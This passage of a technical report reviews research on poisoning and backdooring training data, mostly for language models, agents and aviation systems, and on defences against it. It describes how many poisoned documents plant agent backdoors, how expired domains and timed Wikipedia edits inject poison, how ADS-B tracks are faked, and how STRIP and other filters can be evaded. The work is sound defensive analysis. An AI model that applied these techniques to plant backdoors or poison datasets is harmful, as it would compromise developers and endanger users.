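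In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer by poisoning only the pretraining text. They then put the models through clean post-training. With 250 documents, the attack never worked on models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. This does not clearly contradict Souly and colleagues' finding, because they measured their gibberish backdoor before any post-training, and Hu and colleagues ran each 250-document test only once. With 2,500 documents, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

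The attack was far more dangerous when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that might occur in a user's own request. The 4-billion-parameter model ran the command in 51% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. These experiments do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters for such behaviour. With 50,000 documents and a rarer trigger, the 32-attempt rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, which is too erratic to show a trend.

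In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point, though for fine-tuning. They taught an agent to leak the user's login details alongside its normal work, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. That supports measuring poison by the number of examples rather than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama tests.

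An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples it uses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only the choice of examples. Across three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model, success ranged from 3% to 80%. Some examples duplicated each other's effect, and others worked better together. Souly and colleagues generated their poison at random, so an attacker who selected documents carefully might need fewer than 250.

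### Whether backdoors survive later training

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training, but they ran a simpler test on the German backdoor by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. This test favours the defender, because a real defender would not normally know which behaviour to train against.

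Other results conflict. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, and three of their four planted behaviours persisted after post-training. The fourth, a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, mostly did not. One of the three, producing gibberish, persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, and these persisted through safety training, most strongly in the largest models.

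The newer studies report different effects of model size. In the agent experiments at 0.1%, the final 32-attempt success rate rose from 13% to 52% to 93% as the models grew. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction training, about 40% at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 1.3 billion. That poison made a model favour one named entity over another without a trigger. Ordinary post-training may correct a constant bias more easily than behaviour whose trigger never appears in the post-training examples.

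A backdoor may remain in a model even if it rarely works after post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with example answers, then trained the models on clean data about which answers people prefer. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Poisoning 5% of the preference data without poisoning the example answers also achieved little under one common training method. When they poisoned both stages, the backdoor worked. They conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the first backdoor without removing it.

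### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clean data sometimes dilutes poison, as developers often expect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean examples can weaken a fine-tuning attack if the defender has enough trusted data. Souly and colleagues, however, found that extra clean data made almost no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that it can also make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

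Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A model fine-tuned on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone did not produce this effect.

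Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the task, the more prominent feature, and the effect disappears in ordinary conversation, where there are no number lists. Clean lists without German rule out the task and leave the name. In their formula, the share of the behaviour that carries over to conversation is

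L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1, and a and c express how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the name. Take the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples. Without clean data, L is 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples it rises to 0.76, and with the same number of unrelated ones (q = 0) it stays at 0.03.

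The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, while replacing half only made them less frequent. The attack still needed at least about 500 poisoned examples. The effect also occurred in a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits. With 500 poisoned images, a white patch made the classifier misread 10% of digits from classes that the attacker had not poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images raised that share to 61%.

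This is consistent with the 250-document result, because Souly and colleagues always trained their models with the contrast that Clarke and colleagues first withheld and then supplied. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data included as many refused harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned ones with it, and their pretraining text was full of ordinary passages without the keyword. Clarke and colleagues have so far tested only fine-tuning, on language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with poison they made themselves. But their result is already a good reason not to judge a batch of data safe by training a model on that batch alone.

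### Models beyond 13 billion parameters

Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model. The largest models in the newer pretraining experiments had only 4 billion parameters in the agent study and 1.3 billion in the propaganda study. In a hypothetical training set of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up 0.000004% of the text, about a fortieth of the smallest share that worked for Souly and colleagues. The number of documents needed stayed constant across a twentyfold range of model sizes, so it is unlikely to suddenly become proportional to the amount of training data. It could still rise slowly, and a developer's filters might remove some of the documents before training.

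### Fine-tuning on maintenance and operations documents

A firm that fine-tunes a bought-in model on maintenance or operations documents can be exposed to poison in the model's pretraining text or in the documents it adds. It usually cannot inspect the pretraining text, and because results conflict on whether backdoors persist through further training, it should not count on its own clean data to remove one. It can inspect the documents it adds. Poisoning through fine-tuning takes tens of examples for a simple change in behaviour, and perhaps hundreds or more for a hidden action.

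The firm should therefore ask how many records one person or supplier could insert. A contractor who files three maintenance records a day writes 90 in a month. That is only 0.45% of a collection of 20,000 records, but it is as many examples as the German backdoor needed in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Spot checks are more useful here than with web text. If reviewers read a random share s of the records, their chance of seeing at least one of 90 poisoned records is about 1 − (1 − s)^90. Checking 1% of the records gives a 60% chance, and checking 5%, or 1,000 of the 20,000, gives a 99% chance. Reviewers must also recognise the poison, and nobody reading the number lists would have suspected that they taught a model German.

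Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. *PoisonForge* (2026) found that models fine-tuned with 1% poison differed from the originals by an average of 1 percentage point on three standard benchmarks. The firm should run its safety tests on the model trained on the complete mixture, because batches that look harmless separately may be harmful together. If one repair station's records all carry the same header, that header could play the role of the name Michael, with similar records from other stations supplying the contrast. Test questions should therefore include each supplier's headers and typical phrases. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before combining data from different sources, but have not tested whether this works.

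There appears to be no published poisoning experiment on aviation documents. A firm could run its own by planting a harmless backdoor in an isolated copy of its data, to find out how many poisoned records the backdoor needs to work and whether the firm's checks detect them.

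## How poisoned data can enter web collections and flight-tracking data

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can already add data to the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an outsider could do this and what it would cost. One of the two methods they found exploits web pages that change after a dataset's publisher has listed them. The other exploits edits that nobody has had time to check.

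### Lapsed web domains

Many large image datasets list only each image's web address and caption, and developers download the images themselves. Publishers leave out the images because billions of them are expensive to store, and because copyright or privacy concerns may prevent publishers from sharing them.

The image at a listed address can change even though the list stays the same. Owners rent domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning* because the developer downloads something different from what the list's publisher saw.

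"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined the domains in ten image datasets in 2022. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in the oldest dataset, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, and 0.29% in the least affected one. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of either of two popular datasets, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. COYO-700M's publisher had spent nearly a year collecting image addresses, and some domains had already lapsed by the day of its release, when $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of the dataset.

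This attack affects only developers who download the images after the attacker takes over the domain. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, so must find captions that already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model put a chosen picture in the class the attacker wanted in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

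### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers usually get Wikipedia's text from official snapshots, since the site does not allow automated copying of its live pages. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever a page contained when it was copied. An attacker who knows when a page will be copied can edit it just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call *frontrunning*.

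English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day and copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could use the timing of one snapshot to predict when an article would be copied in the next. Most of their predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

A malicious edit fails if it is made after the article is copied or if an editor removes it before then. The researchers combined their timing errors with the speed at which editors had reversed changes over 18 months, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits, and they doubt that anyone could reach such shares in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers. But an attacker might need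 far less, since English Wikipedia has millions of articles and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now include a *cryptographic hash*, or fingerprint, for each image. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged, but the check is off unless developers switch it on.

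Publishing hashes achieves little if download scripts don't check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

Hash checks also throw away good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash, so a strict check would discard 62% of the images still online. A *perceptual hash*, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

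For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and adding trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

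### How aircraft positions reach public archives

Aviation also has large collections of data from strangers. Aircraft equipped with ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) determine their position by satellite navigation and transmit it every 0.5 to 2 seconds, along with their identity, altitude and speed. Air traffic controllers and other aircraft use these messages, and anyone nearby with an inexpensive receiver can pick them up.

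ADS-B messages are unencrypted and contain no proof of who sent them. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists nonexistent "ghost" aircraft, false identities and floods of messages among the possible attacks. ADS-B is open because any aircraft or ground station has to be able to read it without prior arrangement. Adding authentication would also be hard, because a message has only 112 bits, while a common type of digital signature takes 512, and every receiver would need a trustworthy way to look up each aircraft's key. The messages include a checksum, but it only catches transmission errors, and a forger can compute it too.

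Volunteers send the transponder messages they receive to shared archives. *OpenSky Report 2025* (Sun, Olive and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest, the OpenSky Network, which has more than 7,000 registered receivers. Enthusiasts, academics and supporting institutions run most of them. The archive holds over 40 trillion transponder messages, and researchers have used it in nearly 600 publications. OpenSky stopped accepting data from anonymous receivers in 2019 to keep the quality consistent. Registration makes a bad source easier to trace, but it does not prove that a receiver picked up the messages it reports.

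Researchers train several kinds of model on such data. *FlowATC* (2026) predicts aircraft paths, and its training data come from 21.5 million records that its developers collected from adsb.lol, a public feed, around San Francisco Bay over 12 days in April 2026. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, trained models to spot tampered messages for air traffic control. Their models learned first from ordinary messages and then from labelled examples that included tampering. This approach depends on the ordinary messages being genuine, since a detector that learns from unnoticed false tracks may treat them as normal.

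False positions can get into an archive in three ways. Comparing a radio signal's precise arrival times at several receivers helps with all three, because the signal reaches closer receivers sooner and the time differences show where the transmitter was.

| Source of the false position | What the archive stores | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed satellite navigation | A real aircraft's message with a wrong position | Arrival times that point to the aircraft's true position |
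| False radio message | A message from a transmitter posing as an aircraft | Arrival times that point to the transmitter |
| False receiver feed | A message that nobody transmitted | Honest receivers nearby that picked up nothing |

OpenSky stores the timestamps needed to compare a signal's arrival times at different receivers. This comparison works only where several receivers with accurate clocks cover the same area, and an attacker with several false feeds could invent arrival times that agree.

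### False positions from jamming and spoofing

Spoofed satellite navigation is by far the best documented of the three. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a non-binding safety bulletin, distinguishes *jamming*, which stops a receiver from locking onto satellite signals, from *spoofing*, which uses counterfeit signals to make it compute a wrong position. A spoofed aircraft may broadcast that wrong position over ADS-B, and the bulletin lists corrupted ADS-B among the effects. According to EASA, interference has increased since February 2022 and become more severe and sophisticated, especially around conflict zones. Aireon's *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026) calls the rise in spoofing over the previous two years unprecedented. Aireon sells satellite-based aircraft tracking and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but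 its account agrees with EASA's.

Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, looked for such errors in 607 million OpenSky reports from Northeast Asia. They started with jumps that implied a speed above 650 metres per second, more than twice an airliner's speed. For each jump, they fitted a smooth curve through the same aircraft's neighbouring reports, and kept the jump only if the reported position was far from both the curve and the previous position. They then looked for groups of these errors involving several aircraft in the same area.

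The method found 250 groups, involving 817 aircraft, while a notice to pilots about unreliable satellite navigation was in effect around Incheon, South Korea. It found none in the four weeks before. The researchers had no independent measurements of the interference, but the timing is strong evidence that interference caused most of these errors.

Their results suggest that simple rules are a poor way to clean ADS-B data. Each message carries indicators of how accurate and reliable its position is, but discarding messages with low values would have missed almost all the confirmed errors. Of the 3,065 confirmed during the warning period, over 99% had high values on each of the two indicators tested. Discarding every sudden jump would not work well either, because only about 6% of the jumps in that period were real position errors. Some of the others occurred because the clocks in volunteers'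 receivers drift, which can make a correct position look like an impossible leap. Their method also starts from jumps, so it would miss a spoofer who moved an aircraft's apparent position gradually.

The confirmed errors made up only 0.0014% of the messages from the warning period, but they were concentrated in certain places. In one event on 5 January 2026, they affected 6 of the 14 aircraft that crossed an area about 65 kilometres wide. Such errors would probably have little effect on a model trained on the whole region, but they could distort one trained on local traffic.

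These false positions are contamination rather than data poisoning, because there is no sign that the people interfering with navigation want to change how a model behaves. A developer can exclude the regions and dates that EASA and national authorities have identified, but a poisoner could choose other places and times. A poisoner could also add a few false positions in a region that already has thousands, where they would attract less attention.

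### Fabricated tracks on ADS-B Exchange

People have also reportedly put false tracks into flight-tracking data on purpose. Know Your Meme's *Air Force One J.D. Vance Meme Spoof*, an entry its editors are still checking, describes a prank from late January 2026 in which a fake Air Force One track over Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in Florida drew a caricature of the vice president.

The track appeared on ADS-B Exchange, a site that collects volunteers' data. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance* pointed out that it was missing from several other trackers, including adsb.lol. If the prankster had transmitted a radio signal, receivers that feed those sites would probably have picked it up. More likely, the prankster sent false data directly to ADS-B Exchange.

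*Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F*, a thread on the site's forum, describes a harder case. A business jet appeared to fly exactly the same paths as an Air Canada and a Lufthansa flight, but at different times and sometimes at unrealistic speeds. Several receivers seemed to be following the false aircraft, so a rule requiring confirmation from more than one receiver might not have caught it. Earlier posts in the thread report that a real flight by the same jet was missing from the site, although one user's own receiver had recorded it.

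The evidence for both cases comes from users, who did not know who was responsible. Someone probably inserted the false data, since copied flight paths are hard to explain as a technical fault, but there is no sign that anyone was trying to poison a model. A developer who trained on the archived tracks would still have included the false ones. A filter that looks only for odd shapes would miss a copied path because it has the shape of a real flight.

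### Poisoning experiments on flight data

*ADS-Bpois* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents poisoning attacks on deep-learning models trained on ADS-B data to detect anomalies without labelled examples. Such a model learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs from it. Poisoned training data could therefore widen what the model accepts as normal, causing it to miss the false tracks it was built to find.

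No published experiment appears to have tested poisoning on models that predict aircraft paths. The closest evidence comes from self-driving cars, where similar models predict how other road users will move. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) introduced a backdoor for these models. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), the attacker could alter 5% to 30% of the training data but could not control the training itself. These models output a path rather than a class, so the attacker teaches the model to predict a false path when the trigger appears.

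An outsider may be able to reach five per cent in a small regional dataset. *FlowATC*'s developers queried their feed every two seconds, so a single false aircraft that stayed in view for all 12 days would have added 518,400 records, or 2.4% of the enlarged total before any cleaning. Developers would surely notice an aircraft that never landed, but the same number of records spread over many short, ordinary-looking flights would be harder to spot. Cars and aircraft move very differently, though, so the share needed to poison a flight model could be much higher or lower.

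### Propaganda sites and other claimed attacks

The best-known claim of poisoning outside the laboratory concerns the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The sites republish articles in dozens of languages but have few human readers, and critics argue that the articles are meant for the programs that collect text for chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited the network's pages.

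A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a much smaller effect. The four chatbots it tested repeated disinformation in about 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in about 8%. Most of these references were in answers to narrow questions that reliable sources had covered little.

Neither result shows that the network poisoned anyone's training data, because a chatbot that cites a page has usually found it through a web search. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), a study of attacks through documents that a language model retrieves, explains that tampering with these documents affects the model's answers but does not change its parameters. Researchers could test for poisoning by asking the same questions with web search switched off or, better, by comparing models trained with and without the network's pages. The computational propaganda experiment described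 earlier shows that planted text can bias small models, but there appears to be no public proof that the Pravda network has changed the parameters of a commercial one.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their expired-domain attack. In one dataset, they found a single domain that had changed hands and was serving different images, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. They examined only two datasets and one method of attack, so their results are weak evidence about poisoning in general.

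### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* sets out how an organisation can protect its data at this stage. The agency published this voluntary guidance in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance describes both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks as viable threats.

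The agencies want publishers to attach a hash to every item in a dataset, and developers to discard any item that fails the check. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, but the file may already have been inaccurate or tampered with by then. If an attacker had replaced an image in COYO-700M before the publisher computed the hashes, the poisoned image would pass the check. So would any spoofed position recorded in an archive of ADS-B data from Incheon before the archive was hashed.

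An attacker who can replace both a file and its published hash can also defeat the check. *Digital signatures* deal with this problem. The publisher signs the data with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nothing has changed since. The guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their revision. A signature identifies the person who approved the data, but that person may have been careless, deceived or dishonest.

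Provenance records are more useful after someone discovers a problem. The agencies recommend a signed log that staff can add to but not delete from. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stops the run and audits the data. With a good record, a developer who learns that one source was malicious can find everything it supplied, remove it and retrain.

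Flight data can easily lose its provenance before it reaches the developer. OpenSky records the receiver's location, arrival times and signal strength for each message. *FlowATC*'s developers saved the aircraft's identity, position, altitude and motion, but not which receiver supplied them. If one volunteer's feed turned out to be false, these records alone would not show which positions to remove. Ghazanfari and colleagues see a similar gap in navigation data for air taxis, where three-dimensional city maps may come without provenance.

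Text and images collected directly from the open web have no trusted original to hash. The guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to tamper with all of them. That might stop someone who buys a few lapsed domains, but it would do little against a propaganda network that publishes the same article on dozens of its own sites. The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly, which is sensible for a safety-related system.

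They also suggest adding enough clean data to "outnumber" the poison. This could help against general degradation but is poor advice against backdoors. Extra clean text made almost no difference in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, and in those of Clarke and colleagues it made a failed attack succeed.

### Checks on suppliers

Developers who buy data or a trained model depend on someone else's controls. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), the European standards body ETSI reviewed existing rules and found no legal, policy or standards framework written specifically for AI data supply chain security. The 2025 guidance partly fills this gap, but it is only advice, unlike the supplier duties Part-IS places on European aviation organisations.

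The guidance tells buyers to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from *known* compromised data. This gives a supplier a reason to keep records and look for problems, but a supplier that has missed a backdoor can still sign the certificate honestly. Buyers should therefore ask for the evidence behind it, such as the list of data sources, the filtering methods and test results showing how well the filters work. The agencies want model developers to provide such evidence where possible.

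A company that trains on data from 7,000 volunteers with ADS-B receivers can ask the archive's operator how it verifies new receivers, whether it compares arrival times, and whether it can identify and withdraw everything a particular receiver has supplied. Collecting certificates from all the volunteers would be impractical.

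## The STRIP test and other defences against poisoning

A supplier may honestly certify data that contain an undiscovered backdoor, so a developer also needs ways to test the data and the finished model. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, gives STRIP ("strong intentional perturbation") as an example of a technique that a developer could use to verify robustness against poisoning "before the model enters into service". However, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed STRIP to check inputs while an image classifier is already in use.

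### How STRIP works

A typical trigger makes a model give the attacker's answer no matter what else is in the image. STRIP uses this against the attacker by changing the rest of the image and checking whether the answer changes too. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the suspect image (100 in most of the experiments) and blend each with a different clean image.
2. Run the model on every blend and record the probability it gives to each class.
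3. Calculate the average *entropy*, or uncertainty, of these predictions.
4. Flag the suspect image if the entropy is below a threshold.

In one example, Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's predictions varied widely. When they added the trigger, a small square in the corner, the model classified every blend as a 7, the attacker's chosen class.

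The entropy of an image x is

H(x) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

where N is the number of blends and pₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for the n-th blend. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that gives 98% to one class and 2% to another has 0.14 bits. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend but doesn't compare the predicted classes with each other. A model that confidently gave a different answer for every blend would therefore also score low. This rarely matters in practice, because a mixture of two unrelated pictures usually leaves a clean model unsure.

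The defender can set the threshold without knowing the trigger. Gao and colleagues calculated the entropy of clean images, fitted a bell curve to the results, and set the threshold at the value that 1% of clean images should fall below. This 1% is the *false rejection rate*, the share of clean inputs that STRIP wrongly flags. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through.

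### The 2019 results

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each test. The table gives the results with the false rejection rate set at 1%.

| Images | Trigger | Attack success rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Small square | 99.86% | 1.85% |
| Digits | Heart covering the image | 100% | 0% |
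| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 100% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small pattern | 100% | 0% |

The STRIP paper states that a 1% false rejection rate always kept the false acceptance rate below 1%, but it reports 1.85% for the small square. Lowering the false acceptance rate to 0.75% meant rejecting 3% of clean digits. The other results are very strong. With the small pattern on CIFAR-10, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 bits and the threshold was 0.28, while no triggered image had an entropy noticeably above zero.

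STRIP also worked against several variations of the attack. It missed 0.1% of images when the trigger was 90% transparent, and none when the trigger was a faint cartoon cat covering the whole picture. It also missed almost none when one model had ten triggers, each for a different class.

Ten blends were enough to check an input to the traffic-sign model, but creating and classifying them added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 taken by the ordinary prediction. For an aircraft, false alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. A system that checked ten landing-camera frames a second would examine 1,800 during a three-minute approach, so a 1% false rejection rate would mean about 18 false alarms on every clean approach.

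### Triggers that escape STRIP

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against a trigger that works only on certain classes. They built a CIFAR-10 model in which a trigger caused images from seven classes, including airplanes and cats, to be classified as horses. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. When STRIP blends a triggered airplane with a ship, the trigger can stop working, so the predictions vary more, as they do for a clean image. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold.

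An attacker who controls the training can also try to hide the difference in entropy between clean and triggered images. Gao and colleagues tried this and noticed that the clean images then had suspiciously high entropies, above 3 bits when the maximum for ten classes is 3.3. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports an attack that avoids this giveaway and leaves clean and triggered images with nearly identical entropies. *MISA* (2021) presents backdoored models for traffic signs and clothing in which the two entropy ranges overlap so much that no threshold separates them. In some of its examples, blending in a second image stopped the trigger from working.

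STRIP is also difficult to apply to models that do not sort inputs into classes. A network that locates a runway's corners outputs coordinates, so a developer would have to measure how much those coordinates vary from blend to blend. When a trigger makes an object detector miss an object, the developer may have no prediction for that object to measure. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested STRIP on language models with a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. STRIP exposed the backdoor only when the altered inputs were reliably long enough to trigger it.

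STRIP is not designed to detect poisoning that works without a trigger. A model poisoned with the Poison Frogs method misclassifies one unaltered photograph, and there is no reason to expect the error to persist when that photograph is blended with others.

### What STRIP can show before service

Before a model enters service, the tester may have only clean inputs. Running STRIP on them lets the tester set the threshold and count false alarms, and may reveal an abnormal pattern like the one Gao and colleagues found. But a backdoored model usually behaves like a clean one on clean inputs, so a normal result provides almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

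STRIP is more useful if the developer has the training data, because the poisoned examples may contain the trigger. Gao and colleagues poisoned 600 of about 50,000 digits with the small square. If training images behaved like their test images, STRIP would flag about 589 of the 600, along with about 500 clean digits, and a person looking through them would soon notice the squares. This method would not work against *Sleeper Agent*, whose trigger never appears in the training data.

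A tester can also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and measure how many triggered inputs STRIP catches. Gao and colleagues obtained their false acceptance rates in much the same way. This is a sensible way to check a monitor that will run during operation, but it measures only how well the monitor handles triggers the tester thought of. EASA notes that no protection measure for machine learning has proved effective in all cases, and it wants these systems to fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds.

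### Filtering training data by internal features

Developers can also look for poisoned examples by examining the features a network computes from each example. A stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign may both be labelled "speed limit", but the network uses different features to classify them.

Tran, Li and Madry introduced a filter based on this idea in 2018, called *spectral signatures*. The developer first trains a model on all the data. For each label, the developer then finds the average μ of the features f(x) and the direction v in which they vary most, and gives every example the score

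s(x) = (v · (f(x) − μ))²

The developer deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose 1,000 images are labelled "speed limit", but 50 of them are stop signs with a sticker. The features of the real speed-limit signs have a variance of 1 in every direction, and those of the poisoned images are centred 10 units away in one direction. The overall variance in that direction is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 5.75, so that direction stands out. Real speed-limit signs then score about 1 on average, and poisoned images about 91.

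With a single poisoned image, the variance would be only 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Fifty poisoned images would also be hard to detect if their features were only 1 unit away. The filter therefore works best against a fairly large group of examples that the network processes unusually. The developer must also guess how many examples to delete. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect, which would be 75 here, including at least 25 clean ones.

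Chen and colleagues' *activation clustering*, also from 2018, sorts the examples behind each label into groups by their features. Gao and colleagues list nearly perfect results for it but note that it requires the poisoned training data. A company that buys a finished model usually doesn't have that data.

Filters that judge training text by its content can miss data that makes a model misaligned, meaning that it adopts harmful aims or behaviour. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models on false statements presented in two ways, only one of which caused misalignment. Two automated classifiers checked 400 examples from each set for harmful content. They flagged 76% to 99% of openly bad medical or risky financial advice, but at most 2.25% of any false-fact set, and could not distinguish the harmful version from the harmless one. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment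 Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues also found that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

A developer can limit the damage from poisoned data without finding it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A hash of each example's content determines which part it goes into, so adding an example does not move any others. One added example can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote.

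Suppose 1,000 models vote on an image, 620 for "runway" and 380 for "no runway". The lead is 240 votes. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from the winner to the loser, which reduces the lead by two. After 119 poisoned examples, the vote would be 501 to 499 and the answer would still be "runway". After 120, it would be tied at 500 each, and a fixed rule would decide. In general, the answer is certain to survive any number of added examples smaller than

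(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

This guarantee, or *certificate*, holds no matter how the attacker designed the poison. It also means that if the data already contain up to 119 added poisoned examples, removing them would not have changed the answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

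The certificate is weaker when an attacker alters existing examples. Altering an example changes its hash, which may move it to a different part, so one alteration can change two votes. The 620 to 380 result would be certain to survive only 59 alterations. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since 620 clean models can all be wrong.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on only part of the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1,000 models would get 50 each, or about five per class. Using fewer models gives each one more data but leaves fewer votes for the attacker to overcome. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from little data, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

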